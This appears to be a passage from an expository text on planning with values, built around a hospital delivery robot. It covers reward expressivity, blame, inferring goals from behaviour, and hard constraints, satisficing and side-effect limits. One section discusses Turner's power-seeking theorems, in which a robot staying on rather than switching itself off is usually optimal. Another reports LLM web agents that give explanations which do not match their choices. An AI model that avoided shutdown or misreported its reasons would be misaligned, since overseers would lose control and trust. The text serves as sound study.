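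The person in charge still has to express an acceptable risk through K and *u*. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel similarly object that finite penalties give an operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency. They propose a criterion with an explicit safety constraint.

### Levels and weights under chance

Under certainty, steep enough weights reproduce a ranking by priority levels. With one value on each of two levels, weights of 2 and 1 are enough. Now compare two plans with uncertain results:

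- The first satisfies the higher value for certain and never satisfies the lower one. It scores 2.
- The second has a 0.6 chance of satisfying the higher value and satisfies the lower one for certain. It scores 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2.

The weighted ranking places the second plan higher, although that plan has a 40% chance of violating the more important value. Raising the top weight to 3 reverses the result, with the first plan scoring 3 and the second 2.8. But if the second plan's chance of satisfying the more important value is 0.7 instead of 0.6, it scores 3.1 and ranks higher again. In general, with a top weight of W, the second plan ranks higher whenever this chance is above 1 − 1/W.

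When outcomes are uncertain, a plan that does worse on the top level may lose only a small fraction of a value there, rather than at least a whole one. If the planner has finitely many policies to compare, some finite weight is steep enough for that problem, just as some penalty is large enough, but no finite weight is steep enough for every problem.

We could instead apply the levels to probabilities, by comparing the chance of satisfying the top value first. This restores the strict priority, but lower values then matter only when two plans have exactly the same chance on the top level. Suppose every trip down the corridor has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, and standing still has none. A robot with safety on its top level would then never deliver anything. Most hospitals would probably rather ignore risks below some limit, which neither levels nor weights do by themselves.

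### Rewards on single states

Most MDPs attach rewards to single states or actions and add them up. This works well for quantities such as fuel use, but it can't express every ranking of histories.

Suppose the robot makes two rounds a day and visits either ward *a* or ward *b* on each. The hospital wants it to visit both wards, in either order, so (a, b) and (b, a) should each rank above (a, a) and (b, b). Let r₂(x) be the reward for visiting ward x on the second round. For (a, b) to rank above (a, a), r₂(b) must be greater than r₂(a), but for (b, a) to rank above (b, b), r₂(a) must be greater than r₂(b), and these can't both be true. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both second-round rewards by the same number. We could make (a, b) the best history by rewarding *a* on the first round and *b* on the second, but (b, a) would then be the worst.

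David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved general results of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of histories. For each, they showed that there are tasks that no reward function on states and actions can capture. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists.

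These limits depend on what the states record. If the state on the second round includes which ward the robot has already visited, we can reward a visit to the other one. Koenig and colleagues report that the most popular way to handle conditions on whole histories is to add an automaton's memory to the state, as with LTLf values. One of their examples is always serving a customer within five time units of a request, which requires the state to record how long each customer has been waiting.

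An agent's attitude to risk can create the same difficulty. Koenig and colleagues consider utility functions of a history's total reward. These functions can represent caution or a deadline. Among non-linear ones, only exponential functions let the agent choose its best action from the ordinary state alone; for the rest, the state must also include the reward so far. For example, to decide whether to attempt another drive, a lunar rover with an energy limit must track how much energy it has used.

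### Other agents' unknown actions

A planner may have no probabilities for what other people or robots will do. In their 2023 paper, Grandi and colleagues use the example of the childcare robot that shares toys between Adam and Beth to address this case. Suppose the robot starts with two toys and the children have none. Its values, in order of priority, are still a toy for each child, respect for property, and equality.

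If one planner controls everybody, it can satisfy every value by having the robot give one toy to each child while the children do nothing. But if the robot plans only for itself, each plan has many possible histories, depending on what the children do. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare such plans. *Optimistic comparison* ranks each plan by the best history it could lead to, and *pessimistic comparison* ranks it by the worst.

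Pessimistic comparison does not help the robot. In this model, a toy stays where it is if two agents try to take it from the same holder at once. Adam can therefore block every gift by grabbing at the toy the robot is trying to give away. Whatever the robot does, in the worst case both children end up with nothing and somebody has violated property.

Optimistic comparison does better. If the robot gives away its own toys, the best case satisfies every value. If it tries to take a toy from a child, it violates property whatever the children do. Keeping both toys also ranks below giving them away, because the children can then get toys only by taking them from the robot.

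Optimistic comparison fails in another of Grandi and colleagues' examples, in which several agents share the job of emptying a bin. Each agent can empty the bin or do nothing. The best case is the same either way, since another agent might empty it, so an optimistic agent has no reason to act. A pessimistic agent would empty the bin, because the worst case of doing nothing is that the bin stays full.

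Grandi and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of failure. A problem is *resilient* if every plan an agent could choose is compatible with some best joint outcome. Optimistic comparison then ranks all the agent's plans equally. A problem is *fragile* if every such plan is compatible with some worst joint outcome, and pessimistic comparison then ranks them all equally. The bin problem is resilient, and the toy problem is fragile whenever the robot starts with all the toys.

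A planner can be less pessimistic than this. Koenig and colleagues describe planners that treat nature as an opponent. They also mention work that limits how hostile this opponent can be, on the assumption that bad luck won't repeat itself. A similar limit would help the childcare robot. If the children could make only one hostile move between them, giving away both toys would leave at least one child with a toy, while keeping the toys could leave both children with nothing.

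### Anticipated blame

Grandi and colleagues also suggest that an agent should consider which violations it could be responsible for. They define two kinds of *anticipated blame* for a value that a plan might violate:

- An agent is *passively* blameworthy if the others could act in such a way that the value is violated, but the agent could have prevented this by choosing a different plan.
- An agent is *actively* blameworthy if the value could have been satisfied, but the agent's plan makes this impossible whatever the others do.

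An agent that leaves the bin alone is passively blameworthy, because everyone else might leave it too, but not actively blameworthy, because someone else could still empty it. Emptying the bin avoids both kinds of blame. In the toy problem, a robot that takes a toy from a child is both actively and passively blameworthy for violating property. If the robot respects property, it isn't blameworthy even if Adam takes a toy from Beth, because it couldn't have prevented that.

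Grandi and colleagues don't turn blame into a ranking of plans. To do so, they would have to decide how active blame compares with passive blame, and how blame for one value compares with blame for another. Such a ranking would also be hard to compute. With other agents involved, even comparing two given plans, optimistically or pessimistically, is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether an agent is blameworthy for violating a value. Grandi and colleagues also assume that all agents have the same values and perfect information, and that the effects of actions are certain.

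Blame can also fail to distinguish between plans. Suppose the hospital robot and a person are walking towards each other in a corridor and will collide if they choose the same side. Whichever side the robot chooses, the best case is that they pass safely and the worst case is that they collide. Either choice can make the robot passively blameworthy, because it could have avoided any collision by choosing the other side, but it is never actively blameworthy. None of the three methods therefore gives it a reason to prefer one side. But if it knows that eight in ten people keep to the left-hand wall, it can treat the person's choice as random and take the other side.

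## Inferring a goal from behaviour

The robot can pick a side of the corridor if it knows how most people walk. The people coming towards it also need to predict what it will do. They can predict much of its behaviour if they know that it is a goal planner on its way to the pharmacy. But they can't predict anything from knowing only that it ranks histories by some utility function, because every possible behaviour is optimal under some such function.

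### A utility function for any behaviour

Take any plan, such as (ask, horn, move), in which the robot sounds its horn at someone who has already stepped aside. Let h\* be the history it produces, and define

U(h) = 1 if h = h\*

U(h) = 0 otherwise

No history scores above 1, so the plan is optimal for U. The same construction works for (skip, skip, skip) or any other sequence of actions.

This construction also works for agents that react to events, and in worlds with chance. Let π be a rule that gives an action for every possible partial history, and let H be the set of complete histories in which every action follows π. Let the utility be 1 for histories in H and 0 for all others. An agent that follows π produces a history in H whatever its surroundings do, so its expected utility is 1, and no other rule can do better. If π sometimes chooses at random, H contains every history whose actions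 π might have taken. For a robot that picks each action at random from its whole repertoire, H contains every history, so all behaviour has the same utility.

An observer can't tell from a robot's past behaviour alone which utility function over histories it is maximising. Suppose the robot has taken the corridor to the pharmacy on each of a hundred mornings. One utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it takes the corridor again the next morning. Another assigns 1 to the history in which it spends that morning standing still in the blood store. Both functions are consistent with the hundred mornings observed.

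From the blocked corridor, 18 of the robot's 64 three-action plans reach the destination, so an observer who knows the goal can rule out the other 46. An observer who knows only that the robot maximises some utility over histories can't rule out any.

The difference matters most when circumstances change. If somebody closes the corridor and the stairs are open, a goal planner bound for the pharmacy will take the stairs, even if nobody has ever seen it do so. The observer can predict where it will end up without predicting the route. A robot that assigns a value of 1 to the trip along the corridor and 0 to every other history might take the stairs, wait at the closed door or go back to the store, since all of these now score 0.

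Even without knowing a robot's utility function, we can test whether it ranges only over final states. Suppose the robot starts at the store one evening and ends in the ward, when it could have ended in the pharmacy. The next evening it starts in the lobby and ends in the pharmacy, when it could have ended in the ward. A utility function over final states fits both evenings only if the robot is indifferent between the two places. A function over histories can fit both without that indifference. The evenings start in different places and so have no possible history in common, so the function can favour the ward on the first evening and the pharmacy on the second.

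### The dispute over coherence arguments

*Coherence arguments* try to show that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will act against its own interests. For example, someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and be willing to pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. If they start with tea, they will pay for milk, then for coffee, then for tea again, ending up with the same drink and three pennies less.

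Some people who worry about advanced AI have argued that a very capable system would avoid mistakes that others could exploit, so it would maximise expected utility, and so it would single-mindedly pursue some goal. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected the last step in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. All behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so the fact that a system maximises one doesn't show that it has a goal. Shah's counterexamples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the same action. Each maximises a utility function and nobody can exploit either, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything.

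Intelligence doesn't change this. Shah describes a system that predicts the future very accurately but never uses its predictions to choose an action. He agrees that nobody would build one, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

The best-known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choices between gambles. If an agent's choices obey a few axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility. Shah finds this result uninformative when the outcomes of the gambles are whole histories. Even the person with the three drinks cannot be criticised, because they may like histories in which they trade in a circle.

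One reply is to allow only utility functions over states of the world. Circular trading then can't be defended as maximising utility, because the trader ends up in the same state as before, except with less money. Shah answers that we would need a reason to expect an AI system to have such preferences, and that utility functions over states leave out some of what we care about. For example, they leave out the hospital robot's value of never annoying anyone, unless the state includes the fact *annoyed*. Recording more of the past in the state also weakens the restriction. If the state includes a complete log of the robot's actions, a utility function over states can express any preference about histories, so "maximises some utility over states" would again exclude nothing.

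A second reply allows only simple utility functions. With four actions, a record of ten steps takes 20 bits, and a function that rewards exactly that record must contain the same 20 bits, so it explains nothing. A goal such as *destination* is short and covers any number of situations. Requiring simplicity excludes most arbitrary behaviour, but not Shah's examples, because "always twitch" is as short as any goal. Shah expects a system that calculates with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function had to be simple enough for someone or something to write down.

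A third reply is that training tends to remove the habit of spending resources to go round in circles, because developers usually grade a system by its results and the habit makes those results worse. This is a good argument, and Shah does not object to arguments of this kind. It draws the missing premise, that the system's preferences are over outcomes, from the way people build the system.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker version of the original claim. She argues that coherence creates pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For example, a robot that already cares somewhat about deliveries but wastes half its trips has a reason to stop wasting them, while a robot that only twitches has no such reason because it doesn't already favour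 any outcome. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, accepts Shah's logical point that a coherent agent could show any behaviour. The coherence theorems don't establish how likely the systems that people actually build are to have goals, and this remains in dispute.

### Betting on an unknown utility function

An observer who can't rule anything out might still be able to say what is probable. Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems of this kind about *power-seeking*, roughly the tendency to keep many options open. They showed that if an agent gives great weight to the distant future and has random rewards for the states it visits, its best policy tends to steer towards parts of the future from which it can reach more end states.

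For example, a robot can switch itself off each evening and stay in the dock, or stay on and finish in the ward, the pharmacy or the laboratory. If the utilities of these four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require the robot to stay on, so the chance that staying on is optimal is 3/4.

Now give random utilities to histories instead, and let a history include the robot's commands as well as the states. After switching off, the robot can still issue the command to go to the ward, the pharmacy or the laboratory, although nothing happens. Three histories now follow each choice:

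| What the random utility function ranges over | Options after switching off | Options after staying on | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| final states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| sequences of states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| sequences of states and commands | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a robot that is switched off either way may still prefer asking for the ward to asking for the pharmacy. This preference is odd, but a utility function over full histories permits it. If the observer has to consider such functions, the odds are even again.

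These results hold for most utility functions, but there are always exceptions, such as a function that rewards only docking. Developers also don't pick rewards at random, so the figure of 3/4 isn't a forecast for any real robot. It does show that assuming utility depends only on states can let us predict an agent's behaviour even when we know nothing else about its goal.

### A measure of goal-directedness

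MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with goals when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

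The calculation for a single decision has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, and work out the expected utility EU(a, s) of each action *a* in each situation *s*.
2. Build a family of imaginary agents that pursue this utility with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They choose action *a* with probability

   p(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

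   where the sum runs over all available actions a′. At β = 0 the imaginary agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.
3. Find the β whose agent best predicts the real one. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that it gives to the real agent's actions, minus the same average for a random guess.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, because the two actions then have weights of 2 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability is

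0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess averages log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The choice of utility function matters a great deal, as a few other mice show. The last column allows any utility function of the cheese's position and the mouse's move, and takes the highest score:

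| Behaviour | Score for getting the cheese | Highest score for any function of position and move |
|---|---|---|
| always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| always left | 0 | 0.69 |
| random | 0 | 0 |
| always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the cheese doesn't help us predict its moves. If the utility function may refer to the mouse's own moves, it can reward going left, and the mouse gets the maximum score. This is again the function that rewards whatever the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by measuring only goals about variables other than the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. The final row reflects a quirk of the measure, which gives reliably avoiding something the same score as reliably pursuing it. They suggest making the score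 negative for agents that do worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. An agent always scores zero for a goal about something it can't affect. For a series of decisions, the method adjusts β until the imaginary agent gets the same expected utility as the real one. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, since a longer record can contain more evidence.

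MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent must get from one corner to another past a cliff while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made more of the agent's actions random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent optimal and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved like an agent whose goal was only those squares.

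That second result suggests that the observer in the corridor could infer the wrong goal. If somebody blocked the nearest squares, the inferred goal would predict failure, while the true goal would predict a short detour. Watching an agent in familiar conditions may not distinguish the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only under the conditions observed, and suggest that changing those conditions experimentally might separate true goals from spurious ones.

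The method requires running different policies in the agent's environment, and it may be too slow for large problems. A low score can also mean that nobody tested for the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring a language model's goals about the text it produces, because producing text is how the model acts.

### Agents that receive goals in words

A language-model agent usually gets its task in ordinary language, without the formula that determines success in a PDDL task or the written ranking that the hospital robot has.

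We can tell such an agent what to value and see whether its choices reflect that value. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, did this with agents that use websites. They built copies of six kinds of site, including a shop, a flight-booking service and a restaurant guide, and set 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car. The agents were GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's Operator. In each run, they gave the agent a general value (such as frugality or tradition), a concrete preference (such as vegan food), or neither. They kept the 427 runs (about 76%) that reached the final page.

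Stated values changed behaviour. Agents with a value or preference generally used more filters and compared more options than agents with neither. The researchers broke each run into pairs of consecutive actions and measured how much these pairs overlapped between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.17 for runs with the same value and 0.08 for runs with different values. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.17 is still low, so knowing an agent's stated value would help an observer only a little in predicting its next click.

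Features of the page often mattered more than the value. Six of the tasks had promotional badges on some items, such as "best seller" or a discount label. Agents with stated values took fewer steps on those tasks:

| Agent | Average steps without badges | Average steps with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.86 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.36 | 3.14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.36 | 3.40 |
| Operator | 4.62 | 3.83 |

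The drop for Operator was not statistically significant. Tasks with badges may also have been shorter anyway, although the effect remained in a regression that controlled for task type.

In the headphones task, agents instructed to be frugal consistently chose the first item with a discount badge and explained that this was the frugal choice, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. An observer who trusted the explanation would have expected them to choose the cheaper pair. Some agents with the value of tradition said they would look for a family-owned café, then filtered for more than four stars and took the first result.

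Gebreegziabher and colleagues also found that runs that followed the stated value took, on average, 1.77 more steps than runs that went against it. They report a medium-to-large effect size of 0.13, but their test statistic, F(2, 424) = 6.53, implies an effect size of about 0.03. The number of steps is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent followed its instructions.

When agents had no stated value, the researchers inferred that they leaned towards frugality and conformity. On average, the headphones they bought were at the 9th percentile of price, the milk at the 28th and the shoes at the 42nd. However, there were only 55 such runs, about four per task. The purchases also fit a utility function that rewards speed, because an agent trying to finish quickly might pick a cheap, well-rated item near the top of the page, and these agents did take fewer steps than the others. All four agents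 are also well behind current models, which may be harder to distract.

In *Bridging Values and Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent values but no task. Their system, ValuePlanner, acts in a simulated home with 94 objects. It has a weight for each of seven values, including pleasure, achievement and looking after the home, and tries to maximise the weighted sum of gains over the whole history. GPT-4.1 proposes a list of subgoals, such as a clean table, and a second copy criticises the list. A classical planner, Fast Downward, then finds the actions for each subgoal.

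The weights affected what the agents did. With the same starting conditions, an agent that valued pleasure chose leisure, while one that valued looking after the home cleaned. An exhausted agent with a high weight on achievement slept before working.

Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other ways of running a language model as an agent, using five sets of weights and two starting conditions. A separate model, GPT-5, scored how much value each run gained. It also tried to infer the agent's priorities from its actions alone, and the third column below gives the agreement between the inferred and true orders, where 1 is a perfect match:

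| System | Value gained | Agreement with true priorities | Different kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.27 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 | 0.76 | 10.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 | 0.79 | 10.6 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.10 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.07 |

ValuePlanner gained the most value by a wide margin, and much of the advantage seems to come from the critic, since the score fell to 12.42 without it. But its priorities were no easier to infer than those of ReAct, which gained less than half as much value, so an agent can evidently pursue its values more effectively without making them easier to infer.

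GPT-4.1 picks the subgoals, and the classical planner checks only whether each one is achievable in the planning model. Zhang and colleagues describe a planner failure as proof that a subgoal is unachievable, but the planner may have simply run out of time, since they limit it to 15 seconds per subgoal.

People could infer the agent's priorities too. Zhang and colleagues showed participants 16 ValuePlanner runs and asked them to rank the seven values by their importance to the agent, and the answers were clearly better than chance. But the participants had a great advantage over the observer in the corridor, because they knew that the agent cared about some mixture of seven named values, in a home where cleaning serves one of them and playing with a toy serves another. If the agent could have had any utility function over histories, they could have inferred nothing from the same 16 runs about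 what it would do next.

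## Ways to keep a guarantee while planning with values

People who share a corridor with a robot don't need to know its whole utility function if they can count on a few things, such as it never doing anything dangerous. The hospital may also want to count on the robot making its deliveries. A planner that only ranks histories guarantees neither safety nor delivery, but several designs combine a goal with values and still guarantee something about one or the other.

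### Which comes first, the goal or the values

The most direct design keeps the goal as a hard condition and uses the values only to rank the plans that achieve it. The modeller makes *destination* a hard goal and each value a soft goal, then uses Keyder and Geffner's translation to turn the result into a problem for a cost-optimal planner. The planner returns only plans that deliver the blood, and it finds one whenever one exists, so it is again sound and complete for the goal. However, the planner has to optimise, and no value can stop a delivery. For example, if the robot has lost its voice and somebody is in the way beside the operating theatre, it sounds its horn there.

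The opposite design treats the values as hard constraints and looks for a plan that reaches the goal without violating them. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study a single condition that must stay false throughout the plan. For a rule such as never entering the isolation ward, the search can discard every state in which the robot is in the ward. The search then never reaches the pharmacy through the ward, so it can't discard the acceptable route as a duplicate, and the state needs no extra fact to record trespassing.

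A planner can also detect that a violation has become unavoidable before it happens. If a service lift opens only onto the ward, a robot in the lift hasn't broken the rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking it. Steinmetz and colleagues show how a planner can learn from its search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding only the forbidden states or translating the rule into an ordinary planning problem.

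With hard constraints, every plan that a sound planner returns achieves the goal and follows the rules. If the search runs out of states without finding a plan, this proves that no acceptable plan exists, and the hospital can send a porter instead. But a trivial constraint rules out plans as strictly as a serious one.

A third design ranks histories by level, with a few protected values at the top, the goal next and the other values below. The hospital robot uses this design at its middle degree of morality. If some plan satisfies every protected value and achieves the goal, then every non-dominated plan does too, because a plan that missed any of them would lose to that plan at the first level where the two differed. If no such plan exists, the robot may give up the goal.

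The following table shows what the robot does in each case if it can't ask and a person is in its way:

| Design | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hard, values rank the successful plans | (horn, move) | (horn, move) |
| Danger and annoyance both forbidden | no plan | no plan |
| Danger above the goal, annoyance below it | (horn, move) | stays where it is |
| Danger forbidden, goal hard, annoyance ranks the rest | (horn, move) | no plan |

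The last row combines the first two designs and is probably the best choice for this hospital. The robot never endangers anyone to make a delivery, and when it can't deliver safely, the planner reports this instead of returning a plan to stand still.

Hard constraints give no guidance when values conflict. If giving each child a toy is a hard constraint and the childcare robot of Grandi and colleagues has only one toy, no plan exists and the robot keeps the toy. A ranking by levels lets the robot give the toy to one child.

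Both designs fail if a value is already violated when planning starts. Suppose *dangerous* is true because the robot sounded its horn beside the theatre on an earlier trip. If "never dangerous" is a hard constraint, it excludes every plan, even one in an empty corridor. If it is a protected value, it no longer distinguishes between plans, so the robot will sound its horn beside the theatre again. The modeller therefore has to reset such records before each planning run.

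### Accepting what is good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described how people choose without looking for the best option. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this *satisficing*.

A planner can satisfice by accepting any history whose score reaches a threshold. Reaching the threshold is then a goal about the whole history, since each history either succeeds or fails. The planner can stop at the first plan that succeeds, and it can discard an unfinished plan once no completion could reach the threshold. Satisficing also helps when no best plan exists because waiting always increases the reward. If finishing at step t earns 1 − 1/t and the threshold is 0.9, the agent can finish at step 10.

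But the guarantee covers only the score, so a plan can reach the threshold without achieving the goal. With the weights 9, 3 and 1 and the robot's goals ranked last, (ask, move) scores 13 in the blocked corridor, doing nothing scores 12, and (horn, move) scores 11 away from the theatre. If the threshold is 11, breadth-first search tests the initial state first and returns the empty plan. To guarantee delivery, the threshold must be higher than any score the robot can get without delivering, which here means above 12.

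A threshold of 14 is too high because no plan in the blocked corridor reaches it. Simon thought that people lower their standards when acceptable options are hard to find. A planner could do the same, but then nobody would know in advance what standard its plan would meet.

#### Aspirations under uncertainty

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to Markov decision processes. The user states an *aspiration*, a range in which the expected result should fall, and the planner aims for that range instead of maximising a reward. The result can have several measures, such as units of blood delivered and minutes of noise.

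Suppose a ward wants five units of blood a day on average. One policy delivers three units on average and another delivers eight. A robot that follows the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4 delivers

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 5

The planner can therefore stop searching as soon as it has one policy on each side of the aspiration. With two measures it needs three policies whose results form a triangle around the aspiration, and with three measures it needs four whose results form a tetrahedron. Dima and colleagues use these shapes, called simplices, to approximate the set of results the agent can achieve from each state. After each step, their algorithm passes an aspiration to the next state and makes sure the agent can still fulfil it from there.

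Usually, many policies fulfil the same aspiration, so the planner can choose among them to prefer safer actions. But the guarantee covers only the average. A policy that delivers no blood on half of all days and ten units on the other half also averages five, but it would be bad for a ward that needs blood every day. The extra safety criteria might rule out such a policy, but they are heuristics with no guarantee of their own.

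### Testing a finished plan

Another approach keeps the planner unchanged and checks the plan it returns. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) defines tests for whether a plan that achieves a goal is permissible under various ethical principles. The modeller gives every action and fact a number, negative for morally bad ones and positive for good ones. The value of a state is the sum of the numbers of the facts true in it.

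They test plans for two well-known dilemmas. In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a large man off a bridge into its path, which kills him. The goal is that the five survive. Their survival is worth 5 and their death −5, the man's survival is worth 1 and his death −1, and pushing is itself worth −1. The plan (push) gets three assessments:

- *Deontology*, as they define it, requires that no action in the plan is bad in itself. Pushing is, so the plan is impermissible.
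- *Utilitarianism* requires that no reachable final state has a higher value. Pushing leads to 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing leads to 1 − 5 = −4, so the plan is permissible, and doing nothing isn't.
- *Double effect* has five conditions. No action is bad in itself, the goal includes something good, the goal includes nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has a positive value. The plan fails the first and fourth conditions, so it is impermissible for two reasons.

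The test for whether a harm is a means is to remove the harmful effect from one or more actions in the plan and run the plan again. If the man doesn't end up dead on the track, the trolley kills the five, so his death is a means of saving them. In the other dilemma, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. The five would still survive without his death, so it is a side effect.

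Lindner and colleagues also define a rule against causing any avoidable harm, a rule against using harm as a means, and a rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which also forbids allowing avoidable harm. The last column gives the complexity of checking a given plan:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible | impermissible | polynomial time |
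| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Do no harm as a means | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | impermissible | impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | co-NP-complete |

To check a plan against deontology, a program only has to read through it once. For utilitarianism, it has to establish that the agent can't reach any better state, which is as hard as planning itself. The co-NP-complete tests lie between these in difficulty. There is a short proof when a plan fails one of them, such as a set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, but a plan with 30 actions has over a billion sets to consider. Checking actions one at a time isn't enough, because two actions may each be sufficient to cause the same harm,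 so removing only one wouldn't prevent it.

The assessment can depend on how the modeller describes the facts. The footbridge model has one fact for "the man is dead on the track". Suppose we replace it with two, one for lying on the track and one for being dead. If we remove only his death, he still stops the trolley and the five survive, so his death is no longer a means to the goal. The plan would then fail double effect only because someone had labelled pushing as bad.

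Such a test restores a form of soundness, since every plan that passes achieves the goal and is permissible under the chosen principle. Completeness depends on the planner, as it does when a validator checks a language model's plans. If the hospital rejects (horn, move) beside the operating theatre and the planner cannot propose another plan, the blood stays in storage even though (ask, move) would have passed. Under the Asimov rule, no plan passes in either trolley case, and doing nothing also fails.

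### Limiting side effects

Robots can also do harm that nobody thought to mention in the goal. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how an agent should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm, and proposed two kinds of constraint. The agent must never make a *dont-disturb* condition false, even briefly. It may make a *restore* condition false along the way, but should make it true again by the end.

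A dont-disturb constraint ranks above the goal and overrides it, while a restore constraint, which keeps things tidy, ranks below the goal. A robot would leave a cupboard open if it had to in order to deliver the blood, but it wouldn't enter a forbidden ward. The planner can also add steps that prevent harm. If the horn were dangerous only while the theatre door was open, the robot could close the door first.

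These constraints concern changes from the initial state, so the agent isn't at fault if a harm that existed at the start remains at the end. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm rule is stricter in that it forbids an agent from repairing a harm and then causing it again. It is more lenient about temporary harm, which it allows if the plan repairs the harm by the end.

Someone still has to list what the agent mustn't disturb. In 2022, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, proposed more general limits for cases in which nobody has done so. Their planner must achieve its goal, and among the successful plans it looks for one with the fewest side effects. They count side effects in three ways:

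- facts that the plan changes although the goal doesn't require it;
- goals that another agent could have achieved before the plan but can't afterwards;
- plans of other agents that no longer work, even if those agents could still reach their goals in another way.

Counting changed facts treats all changes as equally bad. In the blocked corridor, (ask, move) clears the way and causes a delay, while (horn, move) clears the way and annoys someone. Each plan has two side effects, so this method ranks them equally away from the theatre.

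Counting blocked goals emphasizes what other agents need. In one example, a robot truck leaves oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. If the truck drives straight to a factory, it blocks all three goals on the list: a beaver reaching a tree, the beaver reaching some wood, and a raccoon reaching a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses them well, it blocks only one goal.

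To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues extend the translation for soft goals. After the truck reaches the factory, the translated problem stores a copy of the state. The planner restores this copy before trying to achieve each animal's goal, and it incurs a penalty for every goal it gives up. If each goal's weight is the probability that the next agent will want it, the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one least likely to get in that agent's way.

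They tested the method on the truck problem and adapted versions of three standard planning domains. The table adds up the results for ten problems, leaving out two that only added irrelevant objects to another. Across the ten there were 52 plans and 27 goals of other agents that the robot could block:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Plans blocked | Goals blocked | Planning time per problem (seconds) |
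|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 |
| facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 | 6.2–20.2 |
| plans blocked | – | 11 | – | 4.9–10.4 |
| goals blocked | – | – | 1 | 14.1–97.2 |

The planner protected other agents much better when it directly minimised blocked plans or goals. Changing fewer facts helped less, and on one problem the resulting plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The times exclude translation, which took up to 18 seconds on these problems and about 50 seconds on one of the two with irrelevant objects. The problems were small, and the researchers describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

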